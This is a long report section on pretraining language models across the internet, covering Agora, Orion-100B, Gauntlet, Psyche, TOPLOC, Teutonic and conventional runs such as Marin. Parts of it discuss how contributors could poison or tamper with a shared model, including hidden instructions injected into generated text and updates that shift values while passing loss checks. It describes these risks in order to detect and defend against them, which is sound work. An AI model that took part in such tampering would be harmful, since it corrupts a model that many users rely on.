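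Avraham and colleagues' comparison of training loss also leaves out the harm from compression, because the reference model, which ran in a data center, used the same compression and the same kind of averaging. The comparison therefore mainly isolates the effect of unreliable machines and connections. That effect seems small. The reference model's loss was slightly lower over the 27,000 steps it ran, though Avraham and colleagues don't give the size of the gap. Pluralis-8B continued to 60,000 steps and finished at a loss of 2.41. When many contributors left at once around step 40,000, its loss rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps.

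The final loss is also a poor guide to how good a finished model would be. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward zero by the end of training, which tends to improve the result. Pluralis had planned its schedule for 154,900 steps but stopped early, when the learning rate was still above 60 percent of its peak.

The method should get easier to run as models grow. Doubling the number of values per token doubles the data sent at each handover but quadruples the computation, so machines have more time to finish each transfer while they compute. Larger models may need more stages, though, and each extra stage adds another transfer over the internet.

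### Uneven hardware and missed averages

Avraham and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models to test how well the system handled slow connections and added workers. They first slowed some connections until the fastest workers were processing about ten times as much text as the slowest. The loss stayed close to that of a run with equal machines. They then added 36 workers with delays of 80 milliseconds. Averaging slowed sharply, seven of the 36 shut themselves down after repeated failures, and the model learned more slowly for a while, then recovered.

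Another experiment deliberately made workers fail during averaging, at rates from one round in five to every round. Training slowed badly while fewer than about 85 percent of the expected workers completed each round, and sped up again once the faulty workers were gone. That threshold is only a rough guide because it comes from a single run with several kinds of failure. Agora now makes a worker quit if it fails two out of three averaging rounds.

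These results are encouraging for a collective with mixed hardware, because slow machines do little damage as long as they finish their averaging. The results don't cover contributors who deliberately send bad data, which the next section discusses.

### What Pluralis kept under its own control

Avraham and colleagues describe Agora as a system with no central owner, but acknowledge that "this run was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". Outsiders could hold only the five middle stages. Pluralis ran the first and last stages, kept four workers in each middle stage, and did all the averaging on its own machines. It also hosted the monitoring and the stored copies that newcomers downloaded.

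A service called the Authorizer decided who could join. It checked each machine's hardware and software, assigned the machine to a stage, and issued a short-lived credential. Pluralis could remove a contributor by not renewing its credential.

Pluralis ran 44 of about 104 workers. Its 24 workers in the first and last stages had 30 percent of the total rated computing power, and if its other 20 used the same cards, its share was a little over half. Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever has the complete weights. This was true of the contributors, but Pluralis had workers in every stage and saved copies of each stage's weights, so it could have assembled the whole model.

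The run was still a useful test of the technology, since contributors did a large part of the work on hardware that couldn't hold a full copy of a model like Covenant-72B. But it doesn't show that a group could manage without a well-funded organizer.

### Orion-100B

Macrocosmos has tried pipeline training on a much larger model. Its system, IOTA, runs on Bittensor. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes a central orchestrator that assigns layers to contributors and decides when they merge their weights. The company opened a run for a 15-billion-parameter model in June 2025. According to Cruz, the run collapsed almost immediately under overload and attacks, and Macrocosmos spent most of the next year experimenting with a model a tenth of the size.

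In 2026 the company ran Orion-100B, which split a 100-billion-parameter model across 48 A100 GPUs, in 16 stages with three copies of each. The GPUs were in five data centers in the United States, though Cruz calls the infrastructure globally distributed. Macrocosmos rented all the GPUs, so the run didn't test unknown contributors, mixed hardware or home computers.

Orion-100B trained on only 1.1 billion tokens over about two days before Macrocosmos stopped it because of the cost. Covenant-72B trained on about 1,000 times as many. Orion-100B shows that machines in different cities can run and update a model of this size, but the resulting model is far from usable. At the reported 9,000 tokens per second, and with the same pauses for merging, the 48 GPUs would have needed almost five years to match Covenant-72B's token count.

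Cruz reports that the run trained about 65 percent as fast as an equivalent data center setup, not counting the pauses. He says a full copy of the model, on 16 A100s, cost about $20 an hour to run, against $50 for one Covenant-72B contributor with eight B200s. These are the company's own figures, and the price comparison is misleading, because the eight B200s can do about 3.6 times as much computing by NVIDIA's ratings, for 2.5 times the price. The real advantage of splitting the model is that someone could join with a single GPU for $1.25 an hour.

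### Models that no member can take away

When each contributor holds only a slice of the model, a network can try to prevent anyone from getting all of it. Without extra protection, someone could eventually assemble the whole model by leaving and rejoining repeatedly and collecting a slice from a different stage each time.

In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) propose changing the slices regularly so that slices copied at different times don't fit together. For example, a model might have two stages, the first multiplying its input by 6 and the second by 5, for a total of 30. The network picks a random number, say 8, then multiplies the first stage by it and divides the second by it. The stages now multiply by 48 and 0.625, which still gives 30. But someone who combines the old first stage with the new second stage gets 3.75.

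Real stages contain large matrices, so the network uses a random matrix T and its inverse:

- last weights of one stage: V becomes V × T
- first weights of the next stage: U becomes T⁻¹ × U

The two changes cancel out when the stages work together, and the machines then delete T. In tests with models of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, the output was almost identical after 10,000 such changes. Making a change every 100 training steps added 1.6 percent to training time.

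Long and colleagues also tried to repair a model built from mismatched slices by training it further. This took at least 60 percent of the compute needed to train from scratch, so stealing the slices would save relatively little. They simulated everything on single machines, and the scheme assumes that most participants are honest. The scheme also can't stop a group that holds a slice from every stage at the same time. Seven machines could be enough for a seven-stage model if the network placed each in a different stage.

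The argument for splitting the model is economic. Contributors will want to recover some of what a leading model costs to train. If any of them can copy the model, they can offer it to users without paying the others, and there will be little revenue to share. If the model works only inside the network, the network can charge for access and pay the people who trained it, while still publishing its code and data. The demand for places in Pluralis-8B suggests that people will lend machines to a small run before there is any revenue, but it is weak evidence that they would do the same for a run costing a thousand times more.

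Splitting the model this way has a serious drawback for a group that wants a model with its own values, because a member who dislikes how the model behaves can't take a copy and retrain it. The network might offer fine-tuning as a service, but members could then make only the changes its rules allowed. If the network shut down, they would have nothing left, unlike a group that had downloaded open weights. Nobody could inspect the weights for safety or disable them either, as Long and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that a diverse group of participants monitor the model's behavior instead.

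A network could limit the damage by agreeing in advance to publish the weights once it had recovered its costs. This is mathematically possible because slices saved at the same moment can still be combined into a working model. At least one holder of every stage would have to cooperate, so members would have to settle the terms before training began, while they could still refuse to contribute.

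## Checking and paying unknown contributors

Pluralis did the averaging on its own machines and could remove a contributor at any time. Other organizers want runs open to strangers without one company supervising them. A stranger may send an update that is useless, copied from someone else or harmful to the model. The cause is often innocent, such as a faulty machine or an out-of-date copy of the weights. But once contributors earn money for their updates, some will try to get paid without doing the work.

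The surest check would be to repeat each contributor's training and compare the results. That would take as much computing as the run itself, and the collective would still have to trust whoever repeated the training. Organizers have therefore looked for tests that need less computing.

### How Gauntlet scores an update

Gauntlet, the system behind Covenant-72B, tests whether an update improves the model and mostly does not check how the contributor produced it. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) wanted contributors to be free to find better ways of training, such as processing more text in the time allowed (*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*).

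A participant called a validator does the scoring. In each round it picks a few contributors at random and takes these steps:

1. It measures the model's loss on a random sample of text, applies a scaled-down version of one contributor's update, and measures the loss again.
2. It makes the same comparison on text that the system had assigned to that contributor for the round.
3. It ranks the contributors it has tested and adjusts each one's long-term rating.

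Write L(θ, D) for the loss of a model with weights θ on text D, and Δ for the update. The score in the first step is:

score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − β × Δ, D)

where β sets how much of the update to apply. If the loss is 2.500 before and 2.498 after, the score is 0.002. An update that damages the model's predictions gets a negative score.

The second step is meant to catch copying. A model usually improves most on text it has just trained on, so a contributor who did the assigned work should score higher on that text than on random text. Someone who copied another contributor's update should do so only about half the time. The validator records +1 for each pass and −1 for each failure, and keeps a running average. A contributor who passes 80 percent of the tests ends up near 0.6 (0.8 − 0.2), while a copier ends up near zero.

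The long-term rating is necessary because scores vary a lot from round to round, even for a contributor who does nothing differently. The order of contributors within a round is much steadier. Gauntlet therefore uses OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games that can rank players who rarely compete against each other. It then multiplies the rating by the running average from the copying test, so a copier gets almost nothing even if the copied update was excellent.

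Validators also run checks that take very little compute, and they run these on a larger group of contributors. An update has to arrive on time and in the right format, and the contributor's copy of the model has to be within about three updates of the validator's. Each failure cuts the contributor's running average by a quarter, so five failures in a row leave less than a quarter of it.

Only the top-scoring contributors' updates go into the model. Covenant-72B's contributors also scaled the updates relative to their median size before averaging them. Suppose five updates have sizes 0.9, 1, 1, 1.1 and 50. In a plain average, the last one would supply more than 90 percent of the total. After scaling, it would supply about a fifth. This limits how much one contributor can change the model, but it doesn't restrict the direction of the change.

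Lidin and colleagues first used Gauntlet to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model, in what they believe was the first pretraining run that anyone could join without approval. The model scored about the same on three standard tests as one trained conventionally. The comparison is loose because the amount of text the contributors processed is only estimated, at 100 to 200 billion tokens, while the conventional model trained on 120 billion. In simulations, Gauntlet gave a higher rating to a contributor who trained on twice as much text and a lower one to a contributor who had fallen three rounds behind, but neither was trying to cheat.

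### Who took part in Covenant-72B, and what they earned

Lidin and colleagues report that an average of 24.4 contributors submitted updates in each round of Covenant-72B, and that Gauntlet used updates from 16.9 of them. Gauntlet could use at most 20 per round, so it probably rejected some updates even when there was room for them. The figures don't show how many rejected updates were copies, how many came from broken machines and how many were merely weak.

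The organizers wanted slightly more contributors than places, so that a replacement could step in whenever someone dropped out. This mostly worked, but participation was lower than planned. They held the learning rate steady for 13,500 steps in the middle of the run so that training could run longer.

Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 different contributors over the whole run, using identifiers on the blockchain. The count is a minimum because an identifier can pass from one owner to another. However, one operator can also hold several identifiers, so the number of separate people or companies may have been smaller.

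Contributors earned tokens, a currency that Bittensor issues. To divide up the reward, Gauntlet subtracts the lowest score from each contributor's score and squares the result. If scores were proportional to computing power and the lowest was zero, one contributor with a score of 10 would get 100 shares, while ten contributors with a score of 1 each would get 10 shares between them. The rule discourages people from registering the same hardware many times, but it also favors large operators over small ones, in a run that already required eight B200 GPUs.

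At Cruz's price of about $50 an hour for those GPUs, 24.4 contributors would spend roughly $1,200 an hour in total. The tokens cover that only if investors will pay enough for them. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) put the peak value of the run's own token at more than $1.5 billion. A collective that pays in tokens can attract a lot of hardware, but it could lose contributors in a market crash even if training is going well.

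Validators must put up a deposit of tokens, called a stake. In the version of Gauntlet that Lidin and colleagues describe, the validator with the largest stake publishes the list of contributors whose updates count. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) examines nearly two years of data from across the network and finds that stake strongly predicts earnings, while the network rewards performance only weakly. The data cover many kinds of work besides training, so Gauntlet may do better than average, but the result is a reason to doubt that a token network automatically pays for good work.

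### Psyche's witnesses

Nous Research's Psyche uses a program on the Solana blockchain to coordinate training. The program keeps the list of participants, starts and ends each phase, and supplies the random numbers that determine who trains on which text. It also picks some participants at random as witnesses, who report which results they have received.

A witness compresses its report into a Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start at 0. When a result arrives, the witness runs several formulas on it, each giving a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. Suppose a result gives positions 3, 17 and 40. If any of those bits is still 0, the witness never received that result. If all three are 1, it almost certainly did, though other results may have set the same bits. If too few witnesses report, the program pauses the run and saves the model.

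This is an efficient way to confirm that contributors shared something. To check whether the work was good, Nous Research planned to have some machines repeat the training done by others. *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research*, by LambdaClass, a company helping to build Psyche, describes the same approach.

Comparing results is difficult because two machines that do the same work correctly rarely get identical results. Chips round numbers differently, and the small differences add up over billions of operations. Psyche's compression adds more variation, since each machine picks the largest entries according to its own slightly different copy of the model. The system therefore has to accept results that are close enough. Nous Research proposed combining several measures of similarity, because an attacker could get around any single one. Honest contributors fail the check if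 the limits are too strict, but loose limits could let an attacker influence the model a little at every step. Nous Research didn't know how far such influence could go, and it described a practical version of the check as "still an open problem".

In the meantime, Nous Research relied on knowing who was taking part. Its *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA* set out a plan to approve contributors at first and open the network later. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes later runs as coordinated on Solana "with no human intermediary". That phrase refers to scheduling and record-keeping, since people still chose the data and the model.

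### Checking generated text with TOPLOC

Reinforcement learning on scattered machines, as in INTELLECT-2, needs a different check because contributors spend much of their time generating text. A contributor could save money by using a smaller model, or could change the results by adding hidden instructions. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, describe a test that Prime Intellect developed to detect this:

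1. While the model generates text, the contributor's machine records the 128 largest activations in the last layer, once every 32 tokens.
2. It packs these values and their positions into a proof of 258 bytes, about a thousandth of what storing all the activations would take.
3. A checker runs the same model over the finished text and compares its own largest activations with the proof.

The third step is much faster than generating the text, because the checker can process all the tokens at once instead of one after another. TOPLOC uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. Even so, results from honest contributors differ a little, so the checker allows up to 38 of the 128 values to differ in rough magnitude.

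In tests across different chips and software, honest runs had at most 28 such mismatches. When Ong and colleagues added a hidden instruction to praise tacos in every answer, it produced at least 67. An instruction to avoid talking about homelessness and poverty produced at least 74, and using a different model produced at least 125. TOPLOC sorted every case correctly. An alternative based on cryptographic proofs would need about 23 days to prove a single 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model.

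Ong and colleagues warn, however, that smaller changes, such as a minor edit to a prompt or slight extra fine-tuning, are much harder to detect. They also note that the method doesn't check how the contributor chose each token. Missing slight fine-tuning is a worry for a collective that cares about values, because a small amount of training can noticeably change how a model treats some requests.

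Covenant AI built a similar proof for its own reinforcement learning system. Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a series of light checks on samples of contributors' text to confirm that the text came from the right version of the model and is useful for training.

### Teutonic pays only the winner

Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026. Within days Jacob Steeves, a Bittensor founder who posts as Const, replaced Covenant's system on the same part of the network with a contest called Teutonic. Steeves had helped design Gauntlet, but had come to think that the mechanism "is limited and won't work", according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking*. He complained that it pushed everyone onto the same hardware and left them little room to improve.

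Teutonic trains a model through a contest rather than by averaging. One model is the "king", and anyone may download it, train it further by any method on any data, and submit the result as a challenger. A challenger that wins becomes the new king. When the contest began, the king's owner received all the tokens that Bittensor issued to Teutonic's part of the network.

In the contest that Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes, the challenger and the king predict the same passages of 2,048 tokens, and the system subtracts the challenger's loss from the king's on each passage. It resamples these differences 10,000 times to estimate how much of the average improvement could be luck. The challenger wins if a cautious estimate of its improvement is above 0.0015, a reduction of about 0.15 percent in perplexity.

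The main contest ran from 2 June to 10 August 2026. Challengers won 203 of the 2,163 duels. The resulting model, Teutonic-I 10B, has 8.6 billion parameters despite its name. It averages 62 percent on 11 standard tests, compared with 58 percent for Covenant-72B, which is more than eight times as large.

That would be a remarkable result for a contest among strangers, but it needs much more support. Nobody has independently reproduced the scores. Dendrite Holdings doesn't name the 12 datasets used to judge the models, and hasn't documented any check for test questions in the training data. It also doesn't give the first king's weights. An early trial in April apparently started from scratch, because its loss began at around 13, close to the 12.5 or so expected from random guessing among the roughly 262,000 tokens in that model's vocabulary. There is no such clue for the June contest. *Teutonic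 1 Chat Preview*, an unfinished chat model with the same name, has an architecture in the line of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. That doesn't mean anyone reused Alibaba's weights, but it makes the missing information more important.

Even if the first king had random weights, the rules let contributors train on text from other companies' models. A group that wanted the third degree of independence would have to add rules about data to this contest and find a way to enforce them.

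Teutonic's contest also wastes a lot of work. It keeps one contributor's work and discards the rest, while Gauntlet combines work from up to 20 contributors in each round. Challengers lost more than 90 percent of duels. The model can therefore improve only as fast as its best single contributor can train it, although a losing contributor may learn something useful for the next attempt.

Quinque and colleagues report that paying only the winner in an earlier Bittensor contest encouraged contributors to hoard models. Teutonic's contributors have a similar incentive, since a king who finds a further improvement gains nothing by sharing it until someone else becomes king.

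Steeves promised a much larger model in April: "We are going to train 1 Trillion." On 22 April, BlockEden.xyz presented the trillion-parameter run as a bet by the whole network. TAO Daily's *Teutonic (SN3) Is Cooking a 24B Looped Transformer* then described a 24-billion-parameter model, and the contest that began in June used the 8.6-billion-parameter model. The trillion-parameter run doesn't appear to have started by December 2026.

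The next step seems to be Teutonic-II, with 110 billion parameters. *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, posted by the user greyAll on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, looks like a copy of the starting point. Its weights are random and have not been pretrained. Only about 7.3 billion parameters are active for each token, so training the model on a trillion tokens would take about 4.4 × 10²² FLOP, less than INTELLECT-1 needed. But each contributor would have to hold the whole model, and the weights alone fill 220 gigabytes at 16 bits per number, which rules out most of the small contributors the change of system was meant to attract.

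### What a low loss leaves untested

Gauntlet and Teutonic both score a contribution by how well the model predicts chosen text. This is a sensible test of capability, but it barely measures values. Suppose one token in 100,000 is about trade unions, and an update raises the loss on those tokens by a full point, a large increase. This raises the average loss by only 0.00001, or 1/150 of the improvement that Teutonic requires. The update still passes if it slightly improves the model's predictions of everything else.

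A change in the model's attitude might not raise the loss. The web contains plenty of text for and against unions, and a model can predict both kinds well whichever side it tends to take when a user asks for advice. So a contributor could weaken or shift behavior that nobody tests, even by accident. In Teutonic, 203 winning contributors chose their own training text for their own reasons, and no group agreed on whatever leanings the final model has.

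The contest's test may not measure quality very well. Dendrite Holdings names the 191st king as the best model but doesn't explain why it ranks above the 12 later kings, each of which beat its predecessor. The organizers changed the mix of test text during the contest, so the later kings may have improved on the new mix while getting worse at other things.

Researchers have long studied how to train a model when some participants are faulty or hostile, a problem known as Byzantine fault tolerance. Some defenses limit the size of each update, as Gauntlet does. Others replace the plain average with one that gives less weight to unusual updates. Lidin and colleagues judge that many of the more sophisticated methods slow training or add a lot of overhead. They acknowledge that Gauntlet can miss malicious behavior, and that one bad update may get through before a contributor's rating falls.

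Checks that protect a model from saboteurs by penalizing unusual updates could also push out the members of a diverse collective whose contributions are most distinctive. Gauntlet's scaling assumes that everyone trains on a random share of the same text, so that honest updates look alike. If a collective's Welsh members trained on Welsh and everyone else on English, the Welsh members' honest updates would look unusual and would also score badly on a random sample of mostly English text.

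Covenant-72B's contributors posted their updates as time-stamped files, which Covenant AI presents as a way to audit the run. If organizers kept those files and later found a problem, they could look for its source and restart from an earlier version of the model, but they would have to repeat all the training since then. Because the files contain only updates, Covenant AI can't tell exactly how much text a contributor used or whether it all came from the assigned set.

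A more direct defense is to test the model's behavior during the run, for example by asking it the same few hundred questions every week and looking for sudden changes. A base model answers questions unreliably, so this would work better in post-training. Someone also has to write the questions and decide which answers are a problem. Contributors can prepare for any test they know about.

A collective can avoid much of this by admitting only members it knows, as the organizers of INTELLECT-1 and Consilience did. A group of universities or unions can hold its members responsible more easily than an anonymous network can. It would still need to catch honest mistakes and compromised machines, and it could use far fewer strangers' GPUs.

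## What collectives have pretrained so far

Three pretraining runs over the internet have produced large models that anyone can download and test: INTELLECT-1, Consilience 40B and Covenant-72B. All three took much less computation than the largest models that nonprofit and public groups have trained conventionally, on one big cluster of chips.

The table lists both kinds. Among the conventional runs, Apertus is a Swiss public project, and Olmo is a series of models from Ai2, a nonprofit research institute. Marin began at Stanford University and now belongs to Open Athena, another nonprofit. The European model comes from Domyn, an Italian AI company, and Fraunhofer, a German research organization. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, from 2023, is included for comparison. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores about 25 percent.

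| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Who supplied the machines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Over the internet* | | | | | | |
| INTELLECT-1 | Nov 2024 | 10B | 1T | 6 × 10²² | Approved contributors | MMLU 32.7 |
| Consilience 40B | Aug 2025 (last checkpoint) | 40B | 1.2T | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved contributors | MMLU 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | Mar 2026 | 72B | 1.1T | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with eight B200 GPUs | MMLU 67.1 |
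| Pluralis-8B | June 2026 | 8.6B | 0.5T | 2.6 × 10²² | Pluralis, and anyone with a suitable GPU | Stopped early at a loss of 2.41 |
| *On one cluster* | | | | | | |
| LLaMA-2-70B | July 2023 | 70B | 2T | 8.4 × 10²³ | Meta | MMLU 65.6 |
| Apertus 70B | Sept 2025 | 70B | 15T | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | Finished |
| Olmo 3 32B | Nov 2025 | 32B | about 6T | about 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Ai2 | Finished |
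| Marin 535B | Nov 2026 | 535B (23B active) | 18T | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation | Pretraining finished 26 days early |
| Domyn and Fraunhofer | Nov 2026 | 952B (33B active) | – | – | JUPITER, a public EU supercomputer | Speed tests only |

No internet run larger than Covenant-72B appears to have finished by December 2026. Orion-100B had more parameters but stopped after less than 1/700 as much computation. Nobody knows how much computation went into Teutonic-I, because its contributors trained in private, but its line of winning models would have needed to train on more than 9 trillion tokens in ten weeks to match Covenant-72B. Volunteer projects such as CrowdGPT, which appeared in December 2026, are far smaller than the runs in the table.

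### How the internet models score

Lidin and colleagues tested the three models trained over the internet and several conventional ones on the same seven tests, using the same software. Their figures are therefore easier to compare than those each developer publishes, although one of the models was their own.

Consilience scored 24.2 percent on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, from law to physics, with four options per question. That is about what guessing would get. But its scores on two other benchmarks show that it had learned something. It scored 63.7 percent on HellaSwag, which also has four options and asks for the most sensible continuation of a short passage, and 76.1 percent on PIQA, which asks the model to choose between two ways of doing an everyday physical task.

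Format probably explains much of the difference. In HellaSwag and PIQA, the software checks which full answer the model assigns the highest probability as text, and pretraining teaches the model to estimate exactly those probabilities. In MMLU, the model has to produce the right letter, so a base model that has learned a fair amount of law can still fail if it hasn't also learned how a multiple-choice exam works.

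Covenant-72B's last phase of pretraining supports this reading. For the final 14.2 billion tokens, or 1.3 percent of the total, its makers switched from ordinary web text to a more polished mix, more than a quarter of which was instructions and answers. Its MMLU score rose from 62.5 to 67.1. Scores on the other six tests each changed by less than a point, and four fell. Nous Research planned to release a version of Consilience without such a phase, so Consilience's MMLU score likely understates what the model knew.

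Consilience still performed poorly, scoring below INTELLECT-1 on all seven tests after almost five times as much computation. Nous Research had chosen its training text for breadth rather than test scores, which may explain much of the gap. It also used a different training method, DeMo. Lidin and colleagues describe the run as still going, so they may have tested a model that Nous Research did not consider finished. Nobody has separated these possible causes. If the choice of text was the main one, Nous Research gave up a lot of measured ability for breadth.

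INTELLECT-1 performed roughly as well as its size would suggest. It scored below LLaMA-2-7B on every test, by less than three points on four of them and by nine on MMLU. Meta used about 40 percent more computation to train LLaMA-2-7B.

Covenant-72B is the first model trained over the internet that performs comparably to a large conventionally trained one. It scores 1.5 points higher than LLaMA-2-70B on MMLU and also scores higher on a set of easy science questions. It scores lower on the other five tests, by at least 0.6 points, with the largest gaps on an open-book science test (5.4 points) and a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns (4.5 points).

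Covenant-72B averages 69.6 percent across all seven tests, and LLaMA-2-70B averages 71.3 percent. Covenant-72B's result is respectable, since Meta used about 1.75 times as much computation to train LLaMA-2-70B. But Covenant-72B's lead on MMLU came entirely from the final polished phase of training, and its makers had better public training text than existed in 2023.

K2 is a closer match to Covenant-72B. The LLM360 project trained this 65-billion-parameter model on an ordinary cluster with about 14 percent more computation, and its average of 69.3 percent is practically the same. By the estimate in an earlier section, splitting a run across 20 sites requires about 1.8 times as much computation for the same quality. If that penalty had applied in full, Covenant-72B should have fallen behind K2. Either the penalty was smaller or better data made up for it, and we can't tell which from the scores.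 Lidin and colleagues attribute the remaining differences mainly to data and training recipes.

The chat version's results are more uneven. Covenant-72B-Chat scored 64.7 percent on a test of following exact instructions, well ahead of K2's chat model (45.5) and LLaMA 2's (40.7). It also led on competition mathematics, with 26.3 percent. It came last of the three on two tests of multi-step reasoning, and on one of these, MuSR, it scored slightly below even the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 chat model. Its makers left examples of long step-by-step reasoning out of the fine-tuning data, which may have contributed to the low reasoning scores.

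Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, thinks people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but would find it old-fashioned in 2026. He says the run used about 160 chips, while a frontier model uses tens to hundreds of thousands. He can still imagine such models becoming common on phones and laptops, while the most capable ones stay in the cloud.

### Why Nous Research changed course

Nous Research said the Consilience run had served its purpose by verifying that people can train a model of significant size over internet connections. The company wanted to produce "high quality intelligence", so it was moving "from provability to performance". It did not give Consilience's scores as the reason for moving on.

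It planned to start with ablations, which are small training runs that differ in one respect, such as the mix of text. The Psyche Foundation's list of models on Hugging Face fits this plan. As of November 2025, the last Consilience checkpoint dated from 14 August, and the newer entries were 4-billion-parameter models named after different combinations of public datasets.

This was a sensible way to get a better model, but it moved the company away from the independence it had argued for. Nous Research listed FineWeb-Edu and DCLM among the datasets it was mixing. Both rely on filters built with the help of other developers' models, whereas Consilience's broad web text was not selected this way. The company also announced that it would use Psyche to train a version of Hermes 4, its assistant, on top of a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. It praised that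 model's reasoning and tool use.

So the group with the clearest argument about values went back to building on someone else's weights, at least for its assistant. It still intended to pretrain new foundation models later. But as long as companies give away strong base models, a collective that wants users has a good reason to start from one.

### Marin

Marin shows how much an open group can do when someone gives it a large cluster. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that the model finished pretraining on 5 November 2026, after 18 trillion tokens, ahead of the planned date of 1 December.

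The model is a mixture of experts. Most of its layers' parameters sit in 384 separate blocks, called experts, and the model sends each token through only 8 of them, plus 2 that every token uses. That is why only 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters are active at a time:

6 × 23,000,000,000 × 18,000,000,000,000 ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This is about five times the figure for Covenant-72B. The Marin team trained for about 11 weeks on 768 of NVIDIA's GB200 chips, almost five times Clark's count for Covenant-72B. Covenant-72B's 6,190 rounds, at about 21 minutes each, would have taken at least 13 weeks. Much of the difference between the two runs therefore comes from the number of chips.

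Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) credits the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation, the charity of NVIDIA's chief executive and his wife, with donating compute for the run. Marin used chips donated by Google for its earlier models. The announcement mentions no conditions on the training data or the model's behavior. Still, a group that depends on gifts has much the same problem as one that depends on open weights, because neither can count on the next gift or release.

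Marin also needed more staff as its models grew. In *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, Hall (2026) recalls that Marin's first model, with 8 billion parameters, matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 16 of 19 tests. The next had 32 billion, and the project still had only one full-time employee. The team started that run on spare chips that the owner could take back at any time. The loss began to jump, and the team had to change the model partway through and move to a more stable machine. Marin then joined Open Athena and grew to ten full-time staff. Hall describes the 535-billion-parameter run as almost boring and says that nobody had to deal with hardware failures at night anymore.

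A collective on the internet would have to handle similar interruptions all the time, so it too would probably need a skilled permanent team to diagnose problems such as a rising loss, even if contributors lend their GPUs for only a few days.

#### Rehearsing a run

According to Huxiu's Chinese news report *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), Marin's team reduced its risks by first training four smaller models, with 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters. These took about 1 percent of the computation planned for the full run. The team used them to predict the full run's final loss and published the prediction before starting that run. Two earlier mixture-of-experts models came within 1 percent of their targets.

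The rehearsals also revealed unexpected faults. In about one run in ten, a calculation split across GPUs went wrong roughly once in 10,000 steps and wrecked part of the model. Another problem appeared only when Dial's team raised the learning rate by a fifth.

Rehearsals like these might be even more valuable to a collective, because a failed run would waste its members' money and perhaps lose their goodwill. But rehearsing with small models on one cluster won't show what happens when 20 strangers' machines in different countries drop out at different times.

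#### How good Marin's models are

Snowball, a smaller Marin model, gives some idea of the quality an open team can reach after post-training. It has 67 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active, and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) rates the finished assistant about level with GPT-OSS, which OpenAI released with open weights in 2025. By Marin's own evaluation, Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size.

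Snowball took about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, a quarter of Covenant-72B's total. A model at the level of GPT-OSS should be well ahead of one at the level of LLaMA 2, so Marin seems to have got much more capability from each operation. Feuer reports that Snowball's base model beat Marin's own 32-billion-parameter model with a tenth of the computation. A better training recipe can outweigh a tenfold difference in computation.

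Part of Marin's advantage would be hard to copy over the internet. INTELLECT-1, Consilience and Covenant-72B are all dense models, which use every parameter for every token. A mixture of experts saves computation, but each site in a data-parallel run still has to store all the parameters and send updates for them. At Covenant-72B's compression, one update for a 535-billion-parameter model would be about 14.6 gigabytes, compared with 2 for Covenant-72B, even though the larger model needs only a third as much computation per token. The machines would therefore spend more of their time waiting, unless they merged less often or trained on more text between merges.

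### Public computers and Ai2

Apertus took more computation than any other finished run in the table. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, which supplied its Alps supercomputer. Because Apertus is dense, training used all 70 billion parameters for each of its 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 13 times the computation used for Covenant-72B and 2.5 times that of Marin's largest run.

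A public computer suits a group that wants a model answerable to a country or community, because voters already pay for the machine and public bodies decide who may use it. However, the group must compete for it with scientists in many other fields.

Domyn and Fraunhofer are trying to build a larger model on JUPITER, a publicly funded supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, that hundreds of projects share. They won a place in an EU competition to build an open model with at least 400 billion parameters that works in all 24 official EU languages. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes tests of a model with 952 billion parameters, 32.8 billion of them active.

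At first, each GPU got through only 90 tokens per second. After the team reworked how the chips share memory and exchange data, the figure rose to about 1,300, a 14-fold improvement on the same hardware. A group of 384 GPUs could then process:

384 × 1,300 ≈ 500,000 tokens per second.

At that speed, one group would need about 14 months to train on the 18 trillion tokens that Marin used. Four groups working together might do it in three and a half months, if they lost little time to coordination. These figures come from speed tests, not a trained model, so it is too early to count this as a success. The tests do suggest that the chips are already there, and that time on the machine and engineering skill are scarcer.

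Ai2 trains on its own clusters, without outside contributors. Its *Olmo 3* presents base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, released in November 2025 with their weights, data and code. Ai2 found the larger model stronger than any other fully open base model, including Marin and Apertus, and competitive with some open-weight models such as Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. That comparison predates Marin's newer models.

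Ai2's newest base models are much smaller. *Introducing Olmicro* (Ai2, 30 November 2026) describes five of them, with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, for researchers with modest hardware. Ai2 is also preparing for larger models. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) describes training software for the next generation of Olmo that can scale into the trillion-parameter range. Ai2 has published the code, so other groups with a large cluster can use it too.

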